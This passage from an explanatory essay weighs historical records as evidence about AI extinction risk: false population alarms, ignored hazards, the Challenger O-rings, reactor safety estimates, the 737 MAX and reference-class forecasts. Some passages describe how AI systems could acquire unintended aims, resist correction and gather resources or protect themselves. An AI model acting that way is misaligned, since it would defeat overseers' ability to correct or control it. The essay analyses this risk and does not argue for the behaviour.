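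The forecasts were wrong in some respects. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) gives death tolls for the imaginary storm of 25,000 to 100,000, many times Katrina's actual toll. Part of the difference may be because the exercise assumed a slower storm than Katrina, and slower storms build a higher surge. *Hurricane Pam Exercise* adds that the planners did not expect the levees to fail, though engineering failures caused part of the flood. Officials did not entirely ignore the danger either. According to the congressional report *A Failure of Initiative*, the risk to the levees was a key reason the National Weather Service, the governor and the mayor issued dire warnings before Katrina arrived.

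Van Heerden also had an easier task than Ehrlich. He predicted what a certain kind of storm would do without saying when it would come, and Louisiana has a long record of hurricanes. People who forecast an AI catastrophe have no comparable record of past AI catastrophes.

### Clarke and Eddy's test for a warning

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy discuss Katrina, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernie Madoff's fraud and the 2008 recession. Both had worked on the White House's National Security Council, and they noticed that after many disasters, an expert turned out to have predicted what happened. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose prophecies of disaster were true but whom nobody believed. They concede that most predictions of doom come from cranks and are rightly ignored, and that people have heeded some false warnings.

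From these cases they derive a score, the Cassandra Coefficient, that rates the warner, the audience and the threat. A warner worth hearing is an expert in the field who has evidence. The audience is likely to reject a warning if nothing like the threat has happened before, especially if acting on it would be expensive. Clarke, who had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, thinks officials heard such warnings but couldn't quite believe that terrorists would attack from inside the country, because they never had.

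The score is meant to identify people who are probably right and at risk of being ignored. An audience's disbelief and the expense of acting help predict that people will ignore a warning, but they are not evidence that it is true, since people also ignore false warnings that are hard to believe and expensive to act on.

The features of the warner are more relevant, but the book's cases can't show how relevant, because they include only warners who were right. Suppose 80% of the people who gave correct warnings were experts with data. If only 20% of those who gave false warnings were, these credentials have a likelihood ratio of 4 and are good evidence that a warning is correct. If the second figure is also 80%, the ratio is 1 and the credentials are not evidence. Von Foerster and Ehrlich were scientists with data whose warnings were false, so the second figure is not zero.

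### Alarms about social change

In the blog post *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), algon33 argues more broadly that many mocked alarms of the past were correct. The post replies to people who compare fears of AI with old fears about coffee or television, as the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun has done with coffee. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people memorise less, and revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses. The blogger accepts that the alarmists got many details wrong and thinks most of the changes were worth it, but points out that this judgement uses modern values. The people who gave the warnings might think, by their own values, that they had lost a great deal.

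This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every old alarm as ridiculous. But the blogger chose the examples, and other warnings proved wrong, such as that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism or that legal gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality. The blogger also scores generously, counting a prediction that coffee houses would destroy society as largely right because they helped some rebels. Even when a warning came true, the result was not always a catastrophe, as with the loss of the habit of reciting poetry.

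### Whether AI belongs with these cases

Clarke and Eddy apply their test to seven current dangers, including AI and pandemic disease, though they leave readers to decide whether the warnings are right. Covid-19 arrived within three years of publication. But pandemics have happened many times, so that was a much safer prediction than one about AI.

People who place AI among the neglected warnings point out that many of those giving the warning are specialists, including Hinton and Hubinger. They also explain how the danger could arise. Companies train AI systems instead of writing out each behaviour, so a powerful system could acquire aims that nobody intended and resist correction. They add that the companies best placed to act would lose money and fall behind their competitors if they slowed down.

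The presence of specialists does little to set AI apart from earlier cases. Deane was not a scientist, and in 1925 there were public health experts on both sides of the dispute over lead. Acting on a warning is expensive, so companies have a motive to dismiss it whether or not it is true. This is a reason to discount their dismissals, just as the public's appetite for doom is a reason to discount alarms. AI companies' incentives are somewhat different, because their executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas asbestos companies left workers and their families to bear most of the harm.

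The most important similarity between these warnings and those about AI is that both name a mechanism. But Deane could point to injured workers, and Clark and Henderson were warning about a known poison, so they were inferring a larger harm from one that people had already seen. A forecast of extinction by AI has to go much further beyond past experience.

The harms in these cases were also gradual or local, so even a late response could help. Britain could ban asbestos after a century and still save lives, and children's blood lead fell within a few years of cuts to lead in petrol. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that led to new rules for a technology, and most of them are accidents or scandals. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil in 1989, the United States began requiring double hulls on tankers. People who fear that AI could cause human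 extinction reply that nobody would be left to learn from it. This is a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete if the danger is real, but it does not make the danger more probable.

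## The view that builders' safety assurances are the record to study

The companies that dismissed warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol also gave assurances of safety, such as Midgley's about lead in the streets. Some people who worry about AI think these assurances are the statements to test. Anyone who goes ahead with a risky technology is claiming that it is safe enough, so on this view the useful record is how often builders' claims have proved true. Assurances are also easier to check than most warnings, because engineers often state a failure rate and then run the technology many times.

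### The *Challenger* launch

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas had eroded these rings or leaked past them on earlier flights. The worst leak had happened a year before, on the coldest launch until then, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). The forecast for the morning of *Challenger*'s launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

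The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F because the rubber ring that sealed the joint would harden in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony about the telephone conference that followed. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak in the cold had been much worse, but he could not quantify the risk. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the line to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they came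 back, they recommended launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly. That evening its engineers were trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know that the engineers had objected, or that a project manager had waived a restriction on the O-rings for six flights in a row.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked what chance people at NASA had given such an accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. NASA officials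 replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former head of reliability at NASA as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything," and traces part of the problem to the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate, because 24 flights in a row would all succeed about 79% of the time even at the engineers' failure rate of 1 in 100. The accident was far stronger evidence against the managers' estimate. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers' rate, a likelihood ratio of nearly 900.

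Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. NASA later reconstructed the early risk using what it had learned in 30 years of flights. The space history site collectSPACE reported the result as a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, writes that the risk hardly improved over those 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents revealed its main causes. These estimates may be somewhat high, since they imply only about a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. But over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

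### Reactor safety and the accidents since

Nuclear power allows a longer test, because reactor builders have published many failure rates and hundreds of reactors have run for decades.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated in a 1957 report that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An unpublished 1965 update suggested perhaps 45,000. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the agency's leaders hoped in the early 1970s that a new study would counter these figures by showing how improbable such accidents were. They hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, and it is often called WASH-1400 after its report number.

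No large reactor of the type in question had melted its core, so Rasmussen's team could not count accidents. It built up their probability from smaller failures instead. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system then works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it, for which data did exist. Adding up every path that ends in a melted core gives the core-melt frequency:

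$$F = \sum_i f_i \times p_{i1} \times p_{i2} \times \cdots$$

Here f is how often an initial failure happens, and each p is the probability that a safety system fails, given the failures before it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three failures happen together once in 10 million years.

The team used thousands of such paths to estimate that there would be about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. It expected the typical core melt to kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. The team could not prove that it had found every path to an accident, but thought it unlikely that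 it had missed an important one.

Three accidents since then have melted power reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, while even the most conservative industry figure predicts about one. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses a broader count of eight in a little over 15,000 reactor-years. Each row of the table assumes 15,000 reactor-years, and the intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events.

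| Events counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| 5, with each Fukushima reactor separate | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 |
| 8, on Raju's broader count | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 950 |

Only the first interval includes the study's figure of 1 in 20,000. The second is too narrow because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Reactors worldwide have since run for about 5,000 more reactor-years without a core melt, which lowers each observed rate by about a quarter.

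Researchers disagree about what this comparison proves. In his published paper, Raju concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high confidence level, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. He adds that the industry's position on liability suggests it has reached the same conclusion. A supplier that believed its own failure rates would have little reason to demand legal protection from accident claims, although a company might reasonably want protection from a ruinous loss it thought very unlikely. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, report that statistical studies have almost universally found that safety analyses dramatically underestimate the risk. They also complain that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical database of accidents, so researchers must assemble their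 own. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) warns that the results depend on a fuzzy definition of an accident.

A fairer test of WASH-1400 itself would use only the plants it studied, which excludes Chernobyl's Soviet design. American plants have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt of the relevant type, at Three Mile Island. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one is about 22%, so this record hardly contradicts the study. A review panel had called the study's margins of error greatly understated. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology* defending the study, compared its predictions with experience and disputed the word "greatly". Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider safety analysis much improved but weak at estimating the overall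 level of risk, and recommend combining it with statistics on near-accidents.

The study also exposed much worse assurances. Experts had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, a claim an AEC adviser called "nonsense". Wellock describes how Rasmussen's result ended this confidence because it was so much higher than people expected. The AEC had wanted the study for reassurance, but it turned out to be a useful warning, tracing most of the risk to small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure, the kinds of weakness that led to Three Mile Island.

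Builders have since claimed far lower rates for newer designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites the French company Areva's figure of one core-damage incident per 1.6 million reactor-years. The world's reactors have not run long enough in total to confirm such a low rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was close to stalling. Software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots pulled it up.

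Boeing had considered this kind of malfunction before the plane entered service. Under US rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. But Boeing put unwanted activation of MCAS in a less severe category because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. This allowed the software to rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing's tests had not reproduced the many alarms that a broken sensor would set off in the cockpit, and the company had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

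After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. A congressional committee released the estimate a year after the analysts made it.

### How assurances go wrong

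Tiny failure rates often depend on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose one in ten pump failures in the two-pump example comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a faulty batch of parts. Both pumps then fail about once in 900 attempts instead of once in 10,000, so the core melts about 11 times as often. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that such analyses also assume that the event that starts an accident is independent of the state of the plant's protections. WASH-1400 included some shared causes, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in a later study of five plants that engineers had since discovered more. In that study, the commission advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

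People also get used to warning signs. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When one eroded by a third of its radius and the shuttle returned safely, officials said there was a safety factor of three, because a ring could lose a full radius before it failed in a test. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge and calling the bridge three times as strong as it needed to be. He found that NASA had loosened its rules for the main engines in the same way. It had at first required parts to run in tests for twice as long as they would in service. When turbine blades began to crack, officials allowed them to run for as long as the earliest cracked blade had, and argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a book on the launch decision by the sociologist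 Diane Vaughan, who called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Money and deadlines make such reasoning more attractive. When Thiokol recommended waiting for warmer weather, a NASA manager asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April to launch. Feynman thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure government funding, although they may also have believed what they said. Boeing had agreed to refund one airline $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX, so it had a reason to treat MCAS as a minor change.

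The people who check the technology may also depend on its builder. The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and physicists have usually reviewed the safety of particle colliders. These pressures mostly push estimates in the same direction, so the errors of several assessors may not cancel out. But rejecting an assurance for this reason does not show that disaster is likely. Without NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000, the best estimate, based on engineers' judgments and the record of earlier rockets, was still about 1 in 100 or a few times higher.

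### High stakes and the burden of proof

In a 2023 preprint, the philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connolly used the *Challenger* case to argue about AI. Price (2023) develops the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, reasoning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency department, for example, treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts risk acquitting guilty people because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks that because a mistaken assurance about AI could kill eight billion people, anyone who wants to set the danger aside must meet an exceedingly high standard of proof. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

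One objection is that the engineers at Thiokol had objective evidence of danger, whereas nobody has such evidence about AI. Price replies that the difference is one of degree, because Thiokol had no large trials of cold O-rings and people who must choose often have to rely on rough expert judgement. That is a fair description of Boisjoly's position, since he had no figure to offer. But he did have soot from a cold flight as evidence, and his team had designed the part. By contrast, Price concedes that the scientists who worry about human-level AI are discussing something nobody has yet built.

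The other objection is called Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, anyone can block anything by inventing a terrible outcome. Price answers that the experts warning about AI give probabilities that are far from tiny. This answer works only if their estimates deserve some trust, which sceptics such as Michael Vermeer dispute. Price also acknowledges that major figures in AI disagree about the danger, but asks whether those who dismiss it have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

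If Price is right, people should need less evidence before they take a danger seriously. Taking it seriously can mean anything from paying for research to coercive policies like those that followed the alarm about overpopulation. He mostly asks scientific institutions to stop dismissing the concern, which is a modest request and fairly easy to defend.

### The assurances that held

All the main cases here became well known because something went wrong. An airliner that flies safely for 30 years doesn't prompt a public inquiry, so a list of broken assurances has the same weakness as the European Environment Agency's collection of ignored warnings. Aircraft manufacturers have certified many airliners that proved about as safe as claimed. Price's own figures, about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, come from an industry that depends on such certificates.

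Feynman trusted NASA's own assurance about the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. It had found only about six. Feynman saw no sign that standards for the software had slipped as they had for the boosters and engines.

Assurances could still be weak evidence even after the successes are counted. In the invented history of 1,000 technologies, suppose builders call 970 of the 980 harmless ones safe, and also 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. More than 98% of their assurances are then true. But an assurance lowers the probability of danger only from 2% to 1.6%, because builders give one nearly as often for dangerous technologies as for harmless ones. A collection of disasters includes only the 16 false assurances, so it cannot show how builders behave when their technology is harmless.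 An assurance is stronger evidence if it comes from a process that often refuses to give one.

AI companies have fewer ways to support a safety assurance than aircraft makers do. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and other industries for use by companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political interactions, for which nobody has failure rates, as well as technical failures.

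### Builders who issue warnings

AI differs from these cases because its builders themselves warn of catastrophe. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same companies assure the public that they can manage their products' risks, but some of their safeguards failed in the incidents of 2026. Someone who distrusts builders therefore has to decide whether to distrust their warnings as well.

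Sellers usually play down the dangers of what they sell. The AEC kept its estimate of 45,000 deaths unpublished for years, and Boeing did not advertise MCAS. A builder's admission of danger therefore seems like unusually good evidence.

Critics reply that these warnings are marketing. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which says that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A system that could end the world also sounds able to do almost any job, so warning about its dangers may attract investors, whereas warning about asbestos could not. If companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and people should ignore them.

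Price objects that *Nature* attacked the scientists' motives without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. But he accepts that motives matter when they affect credibility, and a company's financial interest plainly can affect it. The better reply is that many of the people giving the warning do not sell AI, so their warnings would still need explaining even if readers ignored every company head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley, Hinton left Google in 2023, and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic.

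The charge about regulation is harder to assess. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful AI, which would be odd if he were using fear to avoid regulation. Critics answered that licences would burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI. If critics see self-interest both when a company resists rules and when it asks for them, its public statements are not enough to show whether they are right. Actions against one's own interest are better evidence. Boisjoly opposed his own managers and an important customer, with nothing obvious to gain. Similarly, a company that gives up revenue because of its own test results is more believable than one that signs a statement.

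## The view that no past record fits AI

Failed alarms about population suggest that warnings about AI are false, while ignored hazards and broken assurances suggest that they could be true. Some people conclude that none of these records can settle the question, because the choice of record determines the answer. Andreessen, for example, compares people who fear AI to millenarian cults, whose predictions have always failed. Other writers compare the arrival of powerful AI to that of humans, which was a disaster for many other large animals. Few people dispute what happened in either case, but they disagree about whether AI is comparable.

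### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose 2% of a country's 50-year-olds die within five years, compared with 6% of those who smoke and 1% of those who run long distances. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs belongs to all three classes. Each figure is correct, and the data don't show which one to use for this person.

For someone who smokes and runs, the class of smokers who run fits better than the class of all smokers. But the narrower class has fewer members, so its death rate is less certain, and adding more details eventually leaves a class of one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This advice is little help with AI because the class that fits best, machines more capable than people at almost everything, has no past members, and people disagree about which details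 to drop to get a wider one.

Many philosophers thought the reference class problem was fatal only to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects rival theories, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If that theory requires beliefs to follow known frequencies, the person must still decide which frequency to follow. Without this requirement, the problem disappears, but Hájek objects that it is then unclear why anyone should use probabilities to make decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

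The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once. An insurer can try several ways of grouping drivers and keep the one that best predicts later claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in such settings but cannot solve it for an individual case. A forecast of extinction by AI concerns an individual case.

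### Freitas-Groff's classes for AI

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) tested how much the choice of reference class matters. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across the full range of mental tasks. Five of them give a figure for the chance of extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
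|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Estimated chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

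The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The ranges within the classes are also wide, because the figure for each class again depends on what is counted as a member. For example, about half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, so the figure is 50% if humans are the only member of the class. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has wiped out a species, so averaging over the eight great apes gives about 6%, and averaging over some 450 primates gives 0.1%.

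Freitas-Groff trusts the species class most, partly because people who worry about AI already rely on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Many arguments about AI also concern intelligence in general. If intelligent agents of any kind tend to gather resources and protect themselves, intelligent animals should too, so the claim can be tested against their history. One objection is that animals die out through hunting and disease, which may have nothing to do with AI. Freitas-Groff answers that these are all ways in which one species expands without regard for its neighbours. He also allows that the figures may be too high, since people design AI.

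The class of threatening inventions shows how much of an estimate can come from the method. He listed inventions that people at the time could reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None did, so the observed rate is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is exactly zero, he starts from a standard prior over the possible rates. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

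$$\frac{0.5}{n + 1}$$

From the same history, Freitas-Groff gets 5% when he groups similar inventions together, which leaves about 9, and 0.6% when he counts them separately, which makes about 81. Another common prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, would raise the 5% to 9%. He suggests treating this class as an upper limit because it ignores all other evidence, such as how long humanity has already survived.

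Known extinction threats include asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. They are a natural comparison if AI is another proposed cause of extinction, and killing everyone is difficult whatever the cause. But an asteroid doesn't look for survivors, whereas an AI system with goals might, so he thinks the figures for these threats are probably too low for AI. However, scientists understand asteroids far better than the danger from AI, which could be a reason to give AI a lower figure.

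He gives the other two classes little weight. More than half of car models have a recall within 50 years, but a faulty part is very different from an extinction. Few incidents with AI systems had killed anyone by 2023, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data on deaths.

He also estimated the share of humanity's current resources that AGI might come to control. He compared AGI with governments and corporations, among other classes. These are arguably more intelligent than any individual and, by his weighted average, control about 20% of resources. But they consist of people, so it is hard to say whose resources these are. Across all his classes, the averages for control by AGI range from about 16% to 26%, far higher than his averages for extinction.

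For extinction, the ordinary weighted average of all the classes is about 4%, but the geometric mean, which gives large values less influence, is about 0.03%. The two averages are far apart because the figures vary so widely. For instance, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff puts the plausible range between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He concludes that the danger is too probable to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, but most of the classes don't support a better than even chance of doom. Hubinger's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% cover different periods, but both fall within his range, so the exercise leaves most of the current dispute unresolved.

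### Alexander on the coffee scare

Most people who appeal to the record are less careful. In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander replied to an argument made in a social media thread that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and coffee proved safe. He found the argument so weak that he tried to work out what its supporters could mean.

People who cite a failed warning might be trying to prove that warnings can be wrong, but everyone already knew that, and a single example refutes only someone who is completely certain of a danger. Alexander compares dismissing AI risk on the basis of one failed warning to concluding that AI is a fish because someone wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

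A more charitable reading is that the coffee story reminds people of many other false alarms, such as those about marijuana and violent video games. But it is just as easy to list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone who relies on the rule that alarms are usually false must first show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this and suspects that it may be impossible. He makes the same objection to arguments from bias, because people may worry too much but may also avoid thinking about problems that are frightening or expensive to fix.

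His comparison is slightly wrong. The sceptic needs to compare false warnings with true ones, including the true ones that people ignored, because dangers that nobody warned of do not show whether a particular warning is true.

Alexander also argues that the weight of an example depends on how it was chosen. He imagines someone arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Suppose military strength has 100 aspects, and Russia leads in 60 of them if it is going to win and in 40 if it is going to lose. If someone picks an aspect at random and Russia leads in it, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. But an advocate who looks for a Russian advantage will find one either way, so the ratio is 1. For the same reason, a harmless scare that a sceptic has picked out carries almost no information. A scare from an unbiased survey would count for slightly more, though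 Alexander expects other evidence about a danger to matter far more.

Alexander then finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell warns against calling superhuman AI impossible. He points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how one could work. Alexander had liked this argument, but it too is a single example chosen by an advocate. People who answer sceptics with *Challenger* or asbestos alone make the same mistake. Alexander admits that strictly enforcing this standard would eliminate most public debate.

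### The many meanings of "outside view"

Another complaint is that much of what people call the outside view involves no reference class. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view more, after reading research on what makes forecasters accurate. Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the term now does more harm than good. People apply it to analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, corrections for a suspected bias and distrust of anything that sounds weird. He wants them to name the method they are using so that others can ask what supports it.

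The evidence for the outside view comes largely from settings with many comparable cases, as in Kahneman and Tversky's work on planning. It does not show that strange claims are usually false. Several of the sceptics' arguments about AI do not calculate a frequency from comparable cases. For example, Mueller draws analogies with forecasts of war, and Landau-Taylor describes a pattern in how fears of apocalypse rise and fade.

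Kokotajlo opens his post with someone's remark that people must use the outside view to understand the arrival of AGI because nobody has ever seen it happen. He calls this exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if people had seen many such arrivals.

### Whether any probability is fit for policy

One conclusion is that people should judge AI on its details, such as how companies train it, how it behaves and whether anyone could stop it. They would still arrive at a probability of catastrophe, but mostly from evidence about those details. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that neither past records nor detailed models can produce an extinction probability that governments should act on.

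They accept that no event has a perfect reference class and that AI differs from other cases in degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. They think extinction by AI is much further from anything in the record, and that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

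A good theory can sometimes make up for a missing record. Scientists can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid without a precedent, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Some forecasters build detailed models anyway. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warns that such averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

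Without a record or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters were close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

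Normally people can check which forecasters to trust from their past results, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only about 1% of events, and by less than one percentage point. Let ε be the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will report. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts, the gap between their average scores is roughly ε², while the random error in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). The gap becomes visible only when N is around

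$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}$$

which is 100 million forecasts when ε is 1%. Under another common rule, the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the calculation scores all the forecasts together. Someone who looked only at events that a forecaster had put at 1% would need only about 300 independent cases to distinguish that rate from one in a million, because if the rate really were 1%, there would be a 95% chance of at least one occurrence in 300 cases. But nobody has 300 completed forecasts about dangers that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection holds for AI.

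Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. Price puts the burden on those who want to ignore the danger. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Price mostly asks scientists to take the danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to coercive policies.

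Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This seriously weakens their position, because the claim depends on the kind of estimate they say nobody can make.

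### The case for using several classes

Defenders of reference classes reply that people who reject every reference class still have to make decisions and will fall back on intuition. Freitas-Groff points out that most people are bad at judging very small probabilities and may settle on 1% just because it sounds unlikely. A set of past cases at least gives them a starting point that others can inspect. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that probabilities are useful even for unique events, partly because they let people see who has been right about the progress of AI.

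Critics call the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another one. Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damaging, since some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them shows which ones an estimate depends on. For instance, people who worry more about AI tend to rely more on what humans did to other animals.

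Averaging over several classes also rules some answers out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that newly capable species are the right guide to AI and a 90% chance that known extinction threats are. Using the averages in the table, the probability of extinction is then

$$0.1 \times 6.7\% + 0.9 \times 0.005\% \approx 0.7\%$$

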